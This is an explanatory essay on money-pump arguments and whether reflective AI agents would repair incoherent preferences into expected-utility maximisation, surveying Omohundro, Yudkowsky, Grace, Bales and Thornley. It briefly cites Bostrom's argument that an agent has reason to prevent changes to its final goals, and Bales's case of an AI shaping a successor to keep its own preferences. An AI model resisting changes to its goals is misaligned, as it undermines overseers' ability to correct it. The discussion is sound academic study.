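# Reflective agents repairing their own incoherent preferences

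## Preferences, coherence and money pumps

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. It starts from preferences, which are an agent's rankings of its options. The agent is usually a person but can be a firm or a machine. Normative decision theory sets conditions on how an agent's preferences should fit together, but leaves open what the agent should want. An agent whose preferences violate these conditions may accept a series of trades, each of which it finds agreeable, and end up with a sure loss. A reflective agent can examine its own preferences and change them. According to a well-known argument in decision theory and AI safety, a reflective agent that noticed it was vulnerable to such losses would revise its preferences until it maximised expected utility. The strength of this argument depends partly on what the conditions are and which violations harm the agent.

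### Preference, indifference and gaps

Some economists define preference by behaviour, so that preferring tea just means picking it. On that definition every agent ranks every pair of options, because an agent faced with two options has to take one. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), treat preference as a judgement that explains the choice, so an agent can pick between two options without ranking them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory, takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. An agent can therefore have preferences without having ranked all its options in advance.

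Write X ≿ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Three relations follow.

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X both hold.
- Preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X holds.

Indifference and a preferential gap can look the same in an agent's behavior, since the agent may take either option in both cases. The small-improvement test tells them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of a person who has two promising careers ahead, one in law and one as a clarinettist, and prefers neither to the other. If the law career then paid $100 more, a person who had been indifferent should now prefer it, because it is better than the original law career, which they ranked equally with music. Many people in this position would still have no preference. Their attitude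 is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when either option is slightly improved. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives a contrasting example of two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. Adding one more bill to either pot would make a person prefer that pot, which shows that they were indifferent before.

Critics of the test object that the person may not yet know enough about the two careers to rank them, or that "better" may be a vague word, like "bald", so that it is indeterminate which career is better. These objections count most against the claim that the careers themselves have no ranking in value. A claim about preferences is more modest, because whether an agent would rank two options on comparing them is a fact about the agent, though it may sometimes be vague whether a person prefers one thing to another. On Gustafsson's account, at least, a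 pair that the agent has not yet compared does not count as a gap in the agent's preferences.

### Four axioms and a theorem

Most choices carry some risk, so the conditions apply to prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The expression pX + (1−p)Z denotes the prospect that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The standard axioms of expected utility theory are as follows.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
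|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent ranks any two prospects, ties included. | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry along a chain. | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
| Continuity | No prospect is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1, pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z whenever 0 < p < 1 |

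Continuity is a stronger assumption than it seems. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would accept the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central result in 1944. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome o a number, such that

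X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o under X. Each sum is an expected utility, and the agent always favours the prospect with the higher one. Preferences of this kind are coherent preferences.

The numbers come from the agent's attitude to lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 3/4. A scale from 1 to 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and describe exactly the same preferences. Only the proportions between the gaps on the scale are meaningful. The proof doesn't imply that the agent does any such arithmetic.

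The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem establishes which preferences a utility function can describe. It does not mention trades, exploitation or bad strategies. Thornley uses this point to criticise the habit in AI safety writing of citing "coherence theorems" to show that an agent which does not maximise expected utility will throw away things it values. The complete class theorem does concern bad strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity, so it cannot justify them. Yudkowsky (2017) describes a large family of coherence theorems in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, one of the best-known statements of the view Thornley attacks, but concedes in a footnote that the article's own demonstrations are intuitive arguments and not proofs.

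An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because no numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). This is a problem for an economist who wants to model the agent. Showing that cyclic preferences are bad for the agent itself requires a separate argument with its own premises, usually the money pump.

### One lap of a money pump

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) contains the first money pump in print and credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In the example, a department head offers Mr. S. a choice of three jobs, then charges him $25 each time he changes his mind. Gustafsson retells the story with a dean and a price of $20.

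Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500 and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B, since the higher rank is worth more than $500, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But C pays $1,000 more than A, which is enough to outweigh rank, so the academic prefers C to A. Strict preferences that run in a circle like this are called cyclic preferences. The academic starts with contract A.

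| Trade | Reason for accepting | Contract now held | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | A | $0 |
| A for C | $1,000 more in salary | C | $20 |
| C for B | Higher rank for $500 less | B | $40 |
| B for A | Higher rank for $500 less | A | $60 |

After one cycle of trades, the academic holds the original contract again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle. If the academic's preferences don't change as the losses add up, 83 cycles cost $4,980, nearly all of the salary under contract A.

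The scheme works only if the academic would pay something to satisfy each preference. An academic who preferred C to A but would not pay even a cent to get C would be safe. Gustafsson answers that an agent with a strict preference must be willing to give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to satisfy it, so the dean can always lower the price to that amount.

The $60 is a loss by the academic's own preferences, because the academic would rather have contract A with the $60 than without it. This requires no outside judgment that pay matters more than rank, or that money matters at all. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in an agent giving away money it does not care about, so a pump against such an agent would have to take something else the agent values. Yudkowsky suggests time, borrowing AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to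 Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

Cyclic preferences make it unclear what counts as "worse". An academic who refuses every offer keeps contract A but still prefers C to A. Whichever contract the academic ends up with, there is another the academic would prefer. Davidson and colleagues based their own case on this, arguing that a rational choice is one to which the agent prefers no alternative, and that Mr. S. has no such choice.

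The money pump relies on a narrower sense of "worse". A with $60 missing is worse than A in one respect the academic cares about and better in none. Thornley defines a strategy as dominated if some other available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Taking the dean's three trades is a dominated strategy, because the academic could have refused all three. A money pump is a series of choices, each allowed by the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent with a sure loss.

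Concluding that the academic is irrational requires a further step. The main premise of Gustafsson's arguments is that a rational agent does not knowingly pay for what it could have kept for free. Each payment to the dean makes sense given the academic's preferences, so Gustafsson attributes the irrationality to the structure of those preferences rather than to any one trade. The premise is limited to knowing payments because losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality, and the academic in the story treats each offer as if it were the last. An academic who foresaw the whole scheme could escape this version of it, though Gustafsson has built others for agents that look ahead.

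### Why a pump against cycles does not establish transitivity

Transitivity rules out other patterns besides cycles. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and likes sweet coffee. The drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences, because such a cycle needs more than one strict preference and the drinker has only one. The pattern A ≻ B ≻ C with C ∼ A also violates transitivity without forming such a cycle. The dean's first move would fail against an academic with those preferences, who has no reason to pay $20 to swap A for C.

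A seller could still offer the coffee drinker, who has a cup with three lumps of sugar, a free swap to two lumps, then a free swap to one, and then charge a cent to go back to three. A drinker who accepts every trade ends up with the original cup and one cent less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a pump of this form as a defence of transitivity, assuming that an agent should be happy to trade one thing for another it finds at least as desirable. Davidson and colleagues made a similar appeal to a chain of equal swaps. But the drinker is indifferent between the two cups in each free swap, so could just as reasonably refuse it.

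A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require every step, and non-forcing if it works only when the agent happens to pick the bad step where its preferences permit another. The dean's scheme is forcing against an academic who takes each trade in isolation, and the coffee seller's is non-forcing. A non-forcing pump makes a weaker case against the preferences themselves, because a coffee drinker who turns down the first free swap has the same preferences and loses nothing. It is also an unreliable way to make a profit, since, as Gustafsson observes, the trader may end up having merely exchanged one good for another.

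Gustafsson goes on to argue for full transitivity, but with extra premises, including completeness. Omohundro left completeness out in a 2007 paper that Thornley identifies as the apparent origin of the claim in AI safety. According to Thornley, this omission led Omohundro to mistake the absence of cycles for transitivity.

### Incoherence without a cycle

An agent can rank all certain outcomes consistently and still violate independence. Suppose it prefers prize A to prize B, but prefers a 50% chance of B to a 50% chance of A. Many people make the choices that Maurice Allais made famous in 1953, which follow this general pattern. Yudkowsky describes how such an agent can lose money. The agent holds a ticket that pays A if a coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. Before the toss, it pays a cent to change the prize to B. If the coin lands tails, the prize is now certain, so the agent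 pays another cent to change it back to A. It ends up two cents poorer after tails, and one cent poorer after heads, than if it had kept the original ticket.

Violations of continuity are different because some of them do not expose the agent to a sure loss. For example, an agent might compare options first by the probability of the worst possible outcome, and consider better outcomes only to break ties. Its preferences can satisfy the other three axioms. It does not maximise expected utility, but Gustafsson acknowledges that nobody can pump it into a sure loss. For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what the book calls "almost a money-pump argument", in which the agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in its chances.

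Preferences are incomplete when they have at least one preferential gap, and they need not conflict. The person torn between law and music lacks a ranking but has no cyclic preferences. Many philosophers think rationality does not require anyone to supply the missing ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the missing rankings could be filled in without violating the other conditions. The simplest pump against a gap is non-forcing, like the coffee seller's, and philosophers disagree about whether a sound forcing one exists. This matters because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity, and the form of independence the theorem needs all assume completeness.

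## The argument that a reflective agent will repair itself

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. Predicting that an agent will get rid of them requires further argument, because an agent can stay irrational for a long time. Omohundro made that prediction about AI systems in 2007 and 2008, and much of the later debate in AI safety goes back to it.

### Evolution, markets and self-inspection

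The economists who developed expected utility theory started from axioms that they thought any rational person would accept. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that an AI system with a complicated history of development may not obey anyone's list of axioms. It is easier to argue that disobeying them will harm the system, so Omohundro restated the theory in terms of vulnerabilities, which are situations where an agent uses up resources and gets nothing it values in return. The resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Almost any goal requires them, so a vulnerability harms an agent whatever its goals are.

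Besides cyclic preferences, an agent can have vulnerabilities that involve bets, either at known odds, as in roulette, or at odds that each bettor has to estimate, as in a horse race. A bookmaker who finds the right inconsistency can offer a set of bets that the agent will accept and that lose it money whatever happens. Omohundro argued that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley's complaint about the missing completeness axiom applies to this inference. The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), presents self-improvement as a process that makes systems converge on expected-utility maximisation.

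The talk's best example is a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours. It came back every day for a month. The bird gained no territory or offspring, but its ancestors had never encountered bumpers, so natural selection had not eliminated the behaviour. If the species had evolved among shiny cars, males that ignored bumpers would have left more young. Omohundro concluded that evolution makes animals rational only in the situations they encounter.

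Omohundro (2009) extends the point to markets in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture. Traders have an incentive to find irrational behaviour in others and profit from it, which pushes their victims towards rationality. But this pressure, too, affects only behaviour that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas an AI system that examines its own structure can look for vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. Omohundro expected it to remove all of them, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", a qualification that much of the later dispute is about. He took expected-utility maximisation to be the limit of the process.

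Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a smaller example. A diner with cyclic preferences among three pizza toppings pays a penny for one swap, accepts two more for free, and ends up with the original slice. Yudkowsky concludes that there must be some better way for the diner to reason, since the diner could have kept the first slice and the penny. The example doesn't show which topping the diner should prefer, because at least six consistent rankings would prevent the loss. It also doesn't show that the diner should adopt any of them, because a diner who kept all three preferences but declined to trade would save the penny too.

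### Seven premises

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both move quickly from the loss that incoherent preferences cause to the agent's repair of those preferences. Spelled out, the argument has seven premises, and different kinds of evidence bear on them.

| | Premise | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's preferences are incoherent. | Choice experiments that look for cycles, gaps and violations of independence |
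| 2 | The incoherence exposes the agent to loss. | Formal proofs that a pump exists, and records of how often agents meet one |
| 3 | The agent can detect this. | Experiments on whether people or AI systems notice their own inconsistencies; mathematical results on how hard the search is |
| 4 | The expected loss exceeds the cost and risk of repair. | Estimates of how often losses occur, how large they are and what a repair costs |
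| 5 | The agent takes the loss as a reason to change its preferences and not only its conduct. | Philosophical argument about what such an agent has reason to do; experiments that confront people with their inconsistency and record what they change |
| 6 | The agent is able to change its preferences. | Studies of people who try to; tests of whether an AI system can edit or retrain itself |
| 7 | Repeated repairs end in expected-utility coherence. | Formal models of repair; the record of people who have reflected for a long time |

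An agent that satisfies the first six premises makes one repair. The seventh premise could still be false, even if every repair was worthwhile. One repair might create an incoherence somewhere else, or the agent might run out of repairs worth making while some incoherence remained.

Neither Omohundro nor Yudkowsky defends the seventh premise in its strictest form. Self-Aware Systems' *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a set of slides from Omohundro's company, describes convergence on the most rational system that an agent's resources allow, with new resources allowing greater rationality. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems. He adds that a powerful AI system might go in circles only where avoiding them was too hard to compute, and that people would then be unable to spot the circles either, so the system would look coherent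 to them. This claim is about how the system appears to weaker observers, so it could be true of a system that had never finished repairing itself.

Incoherence also becomes harder to detect as the number of options grows. The diner can find a cycle among three toppings by comparing three pairs. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Violations of independence involve lotteries over the options, and there are infinitely many lotteries, so no agent could check them one by one. It would need a general method for finding faults in its preferences, or it would have to check only the choices it expects to face.

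### When the pressure is strong enough to matter

AI researcher Katja Grace sets out conditions that resemble four of these premises in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). Without outside intervention, an incoherence will change an agent only if:

- the agent can detect it;
- the realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to give the problem priority;
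- the possibility of loss motivates the agent to become coherent;
- the agent is in a position to alter its own preferences.

Grace calls the resulting incentive a "coherence force". It pushes agents towards coherence, other things being equal, but may often be too weak to matter. The condition about motivation can fail because an agent might decide that losing the money is good, since each exchange that led to the loss was good. Grace also doubts whether an incoherent agent should want to reform, though she guesses that in practice such agents often do.

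An agent can also become coherent without any effort. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that designers have an incentive to build coherent systems and that coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Neither route requires the agent to notice its own cycles or care about them, and neither lends much support to the argument about reflection. If developers train the cycles out of an AI system, the system becomes coherent but has not repaired itself. A finding that newer systems are more coherent than older ones would therefore not test the fifth premise.

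### What a repair costs

Omohundro argues that self-improvement is worth the resources it takes because the agent uses them once and benefits for the rest of its existence. Whether this makes a repair worthwhile depends on how often the incoherence would otherwise lead to a loss.

If the academic who loses $60 in one cycle of the dean's trades has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of meeting such a dean, the expected loss is $60 × 0.001, or 6 cents a year. If getting rid of the cyclic preferences would take $5 worth of time and effort, the repair would take about 83 years to pay for itself. An academic who could earn more than 1.2% a year on the $5 should never make the repair, however long they expected to live. An agent with the same preferences but in different circumstances, trading all day and suffering 1,000 such losses a year, would lose $60,000 a year. For that agent, the repair would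 pay for itself the first time it prevented a loss.

A repair can also go wrong. If the agent expects n losses a year of size L over the T years for which the repair will last, the repair pays when

n × L × T > C + q × V,

where C is the cost of making the repair, q is the probability of damaging something else the agent values, and V is how much the agent would then lose. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying something worth $1 million, the risk would add $100 to the $5 cost. The academic would then need 1,750 years to recover the cost, but the busy trader would need to avoid only two losses.

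Omohundro warns that a subtle change to a system's goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. He therefore expects such a system to study itself carefully before changing anything. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent generally has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But he allows exceptions, such as when an agent drops part of its utility function because storing that part would use a lot of resources compared with the chance of ever needing it. There too the agent weighs a certain loss against an unlikely event, but the result is a simpler set of goals, which may leave some options unranked.

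Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined Omohundro's prediction and four others in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. In their case study of his prediction, which also appeared online as *AI prediction case study 5*, they accept that an AI system could develop as Omohundro describes. But they think he has not supported the assumptions behind his stronger claim, that almost any system would, and they note that humans do not seem to fit it. They raise four doubts about the drive to become an expected-utility maximiser.

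The first is that calculating the expected utility of every action takes too many resources, so a real agent can get only part of the benefit of being rational. Omohundro says the same, and a comparison of benefits and drawbacks can allow for it.

Their worry about lost values is more serious, because an expected-utility maximiser will sacrifice anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in expected utility. An agent that became one might leave out something it cared about and lose it for good, and it could not estimate that loss in advance. In the formula above, V would be very large and q unknown. This is a good reason for an agent not to replace all its preferences at once with a single utility function, but a weaker reason for the diner to keep a cycle among three pizza toppings, where a mistake would do little harm.

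Armstrong and his co-authors also observe that an agent that could be exploited in theory may rarely be exploited in practice. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same blatant scheme. An expected-utility maximiser would not tolerate even small avoidable losses, but an agent that is not yet one might. This is a problem for the cost comparison, which multiplies losses by their probabilities as an expected-utility maximiser would. An agent that violates independence might not weigh the risks of a repair that way. The problem is smallest when the losses are frequent and nearly certain, because the agent can then count them.

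A group of agents might agree to forgo individual rationality for group cohesion. An agent in such a group could lose more by becoming an expected-utility maximiser than by being exploited occasionally. The pressure on an agent to repair its preferences is strongest where agents compete and somebody is likely to exploit a weakness.

### Bales's three objections

The philosopher Adam Bales makes a broader objection in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies* that Harris summarises for the Global Priorities Institute. Bales rejects all three claims of an argument inspired by Omohundro and Yudkowsky: advanced AI will avoid exploitation (falling for a money pump), avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. Bales doubts that AI systems will modify themselves in the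 way Omohundro expected, and so considers everything that might make them more capable, including human engineering and competition between systems.

Avoiding exploitation does not require continuity. Bales takes this point from Gustafsson and imagines an AI system that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay the same fixed sum to remove a 0.1% chance of that outcome as to remove a 10% chance. The system suffers no sure loss, though its behaviour may look strange, and it is also hard to exploit. If a stranger promised it something of infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether some other use of the £100 would serve its goals better.

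Omohundro could reply by giving up continuity. Mathematicians have modeled agents that satisfy the other axioms without it, and such agents would still have orderly preferences. This would weaken the seventh premise, since repairs would no longer have to end in a single utility function. Thornley denies that avoiding exploitation requires completeness, and if this is right, the premise would be weaker still.

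**Advanced AI may remain exploitable.** Bales points to companies, which face fierce competition but often let their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board has three directors choosing between three plans. Alice ranks the plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y (Alice and Bob), Y to Z (Bob and Carol), and Z to X (Alice and Carol), so the board's preferences are cyclic even though each director's are consistent. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because the cycles do little harm or because voting has other advantages.

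Omohundro never held that competition alone forces agents to be coherent, which is the idea the example counts against. In the 2008 lecture, he said that competitors remove only the irrationality they are exploiting, and that conflicts between rational parts often make the whole irrational. A board could change its voting rule but not its directors' preferences, whereas a self-modifying AI system might be able to change the parts that conflict.

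Greater intelligence may also make coherence harder. Animals tend to choose more consistently than people do, and Bales suggests this is because an agent that represents the world in more detail has more preferences to keep in order. On Omohundro's view, humans and animals both evolved without the ability to inspect and edit their own preferences, so neither shows what a system with that ability would do. If so, the evidence about animals does not count against the prediction, but this gives no reason to think that self-inspection would improve as fast as an agent's preferences grow more complex.

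Bales also argues that immunity to money pumps brings only modest benefits. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the means to do so. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter needs access to it. And an exploiter who fails with a money pump can turn to fraud, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market, none of which depends on incoherent preferences.

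However, the bird flying at the bumper lost time and energy with no one exploiting it. Bales accepts that this can happen, but thinks it gives an agent reason to be immune only to losses that are likely to arise naturally. Bales also concedes that an adversary who obtained an AI system's source code might find the system easier to exploit. If thousands of copies of a system run with the same preferences, one cycle can cause thousands of losses, which puts the system closer to the busy trader's position than to the academic's.

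Becoming more coherent takes effort that an agent could put into something else, such as understanding financial markets better. Maximising expected utility over finely described states of the world is also computationally intractable, meaning the computation needed grows too fast for any realistic machine. Coarser descriptions or approximations require less computation, but the system then loses detail or accuracy.

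Bales's most original point is that an AI system with cyclic preferences may have reason not to remove the cycle from a successor it can shape. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without the cycle must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor is paying to make things worse. The objection assumes that the original cares about the outcomes, whichever system brings them about.

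Keeping the cycle also costs money. At the dean's $20 a trade, a successor that ranks A above B and B above C would pay at most $40 to go from C to B to A, then stop. A successor that kept the cycle would pay $60 each time around it, for as long as the offers continued. So Bales's objection is strongest where offers are rare. Bales does accept a weaker form of the prediction, in which the pressure brings AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

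**Any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility.** Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. An observer can suppose that it preferred a banana to an apple at the first moment, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. On that description the agent has maximised expected utility, so saying that a system maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour. As a remedy, Bales proposes finding out which utility functions AI systems are likely to have, for example by studying how developers train them.

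Grace had answered a similar objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah by separating an agent's preferences from an observer's description of its behaviour. In Grace's example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot go in the mornings. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence. But perhaps it prefers that the user have a gym membership, a better one if possible, and more money, and weighs these preferences differently in each comparison. If so, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, however its behaviour looks from outside. The reply works only for systems that have preferences distinct from their behaviour, and Grace admits it is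 unclear what counts as a preference inside a machine.

Grace also guesses that reformed agents will tend to end up close to where they began, only less conflicted. Suppose an agent has no preference about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. Filling this preferential gap is a step towards completion, in which the agent ranks every pair of options. Grace expects the agent to settle on a price of about twelve blue balls, and thinks it much less likely to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. Grace also expects it to pursue its goals more effectively, since it would no longer work for something at one moment and against it the next. Grace presents these as plausible hypotheses, without experimental evidence. Even if they are right, two agents could stay close to the same starting point and still disagree. If one settled on a price of eleven and the other on fourteen,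 they would make opposite choices whenever the price was twelve or thirteen.

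## Theory: whether an agent with cyclic preferences has reason to change them

The argument for self-repair assumes that an agent will treat its losses as a reason to change its preferences. Grace has asked why it should. The diner who paid a penny to end up with the original slice of pizza had also welcomed each exchange along the way. An agent could judge each exchange separately, ignore the overall loss, and repeat the cycle.

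### Apples at two prices

Grace illustrates the problem with an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. The agent has two sets of indifference curves, which join combinations of goods it likes equally, and the two sets cross. If it starts with four apples, it can sell two for $1 each and spend the $2 on one apple, leaving it with three. It can then sell one of the three for $2 and buy two at $1 each, which brings it back to four. It is indifferent to each trade. By repeating such trades, it can get from any combination of apples and dollars to any other, so its preferences seem to imply that all combinations are equally good. Other goods are affected too, since a loaf of bread worth $2 is worth both one apple and two.

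Grace compared this to logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent that values everything equally has as much reason to say that becoming less coherent would be good as to say that becoming more coherent would be. Grace did not think real people were in this position, because slightly inconsistent people don't regard everything as equally good. Her impression was that they become more coherent with time, but she could not find an argument that explained why they become more coherent rather than less.

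The trouble spreads in the apple example because Grace chains indifferences together. If four apples are as good as two apples and $2, and those are as good as three apples, then four apples are as good as three. That step relies on transitivity, one of the rules that an incoherent agent breaks. Offered a direct choice, the agent may prefer four apples to three. Similarly, the academic who traded with the dean has a chain of three preferences that leads from contract A to contract A minus $60, but in a direct comparison prefers to keep the $60. So Grace's question becomes why the agent should follow the direct comparison rather than the chain.

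An answer may lie in how an agent should choose from several options when its preferences over them run in a circle. Whichever option it picks, there is another it prefers, so it can't follow a rule that forbids picking such options. Gustafsson uses a weaker rule, the uncovered-choice rule, which lets the agent choose any option that no available option covers. Option X covers option Y if the agent prefers X to Y and also prefers X to every option it likes less than Y. Suppose the agent still prefers A− to B, and C to A−, where A− is A minus a small payment.

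| Option | Beats | Loses to | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C | nothing |
| A− | B | A, C | A |
| B | C | A, A− | nothing |
| C | A, A− | B | nothing |

The rule permits A, B and C and forbids only A−, the option a money pump leaves the agent with. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, contrasts it with a looser rule that Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1972, which permits every option in a cycle unless something outside the cycle beats it. A− belongs to a larger cycle (A over A−, A− over B, B over C, C over A), so Schwartz's rule permits it. An agent that is untroubled by its losses could be following a rule like Schwartz's. The case for the stricter rule, as Thoma presents it, is that nobody has a reason to take a covered option when they could have the option that covers it. This is convincing when the two options differ only in that the covered one leaves the agent with less money.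 The argument gives the agent a reason to avoid the loss, but the agent might be able to do that without changing its preferences.

### The cycle over repairs

If the agent does decide to change its preferences, it can break the cycle by reversing any one of the three, and each reversal leaves a consistent ranking.

| Preference reversed | New ranking | Favourite |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A |
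| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |

Suppose also that all three items are available, so that the agent gets its new favourite after the repair, and that it cares only about which item it gets. Choosing a repair then amounts to choosing an item. Because the agent prefers A to B, it prefers the repair that leads to A over the one that leads to B. For the same reason, it prefers the repair that leads to B over the one that leads to C, and the one that leads to C over the one that leads to A. Its preferences over the repairs therefore form the same cycle as its preferences over the items.

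The agent therefore cannot use its present preferences to find a best repair. Someone selling repairs could even money-pump it by charging a little each time it changed its mind about which one to have, but only until the agent carried one out. After the repair that leads to A, it prefers A to C and has no wish to switch. If it chose among the repairs at random, it would be satisfied with whichever one it got.

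The agent has a reason to make some repair rather than be pumped, even though its preferences over the repairs form a cycle and it has no reason to favour any particular one. It prefers A− to B, so if those were the only options, it would pay for A rather than make the repair that gives it B for free. But another repair gives it A for free. Whichever item the agent might pay to keep, some repair gives it the same item without the payment, and A− is the only one of the four outcomes that another outcome covers.

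If the agent cared about which preferences it had, and not just about the item, its preferences over repairs might not be cyclic. It could also replace a preference with a tie or a gap, which adds more possible repairs. Bales observes that an acyclic successor will sometimes pay to make things worse by the original system's standards. Both this and the cycle over repairs arise because every reversal overrides a preference that the agent still has when it is deciding.

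### Keeping the preferences and changing the conduct

An agent that only needs to avoid A− could keep its preferences and change its behavior. The simplest way is to refuse all trades, but the agent would then also turn down plain improvements, such as the same contract with a better office.

An agent with a good memory could be more selective and refuse to pay for anything it had already given up, so it would turn down the dean's third trade. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that Gustafsson excludes this defence by assumption. The assumption, called decision-tree separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has passed up. "Memoryless" is a little unfair, since Gustafsson's agent may remember everything but cannot treat a lost opportunity as a reason for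 its present choice. One participant defends the memoryless setting as a toy problem that illustrates the main issue. Another replies that an agent may care about whole histories and not only about where it ends up, and that money pumps prove much less about such an agent.

Foresight looks like a better defence. Suppose the agent starts with A and knows that a trader will offer C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, stopping at the first refusal. It can reason backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. At the last offer it would accept A−, because it prefers A− to B. Taking B at the second offer would therefore leave it with A−, so it would keep C, which it prefers. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A and ending with C, and it takes C because it prefers C to A. The agent makes one free trade and loses nothing.

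### Pumps that defeat foresight

By the 1990s many philosophers thought foresight was enough to answer the money pump. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz admits that he argued for this view in 1995, before finding a counterexample in 1997. In the counterexample, a persistent trader repeats any offer that the agent refuses.

A simplified version has three rounds. The agent ends up with A if it accepts no offers, C if it accepts one, B if it accepts two and A− if it accepts all three. It will accept any offer in the last round, because each offer is for something it prefers to what it has. Knowing this, it will accept in the second round as well. In the first round, therefore, refusing leads to two trades and B, while accepting leads to three trades and A−. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts every offer and pays for what it had at the start. Rabinowicz proves that the same result holds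 for any number of rounds and any length of cycle, provided the payments never become large enough to reverse a preference.

The argument's weak point is that backward induction requires the agent to predict its choices even in situations it could reach only by making a mistake, and an agent that has made one mistake has less reason to trust itself not to make another. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removes this weakness with a scheme called the Upfront Money Pump. The agent holds A and knows that it will get up to three offers, which end once it accepts one. The table follows the agent's reasoning, starting from the last offer.

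| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Accepts |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, from the third offer | Accepts |
| First: pay a small sum to keep A | A− | B, from the second offer | Accepts |

The agent pays at once and the trader goes away. It could have kept A for free by refusing three times.

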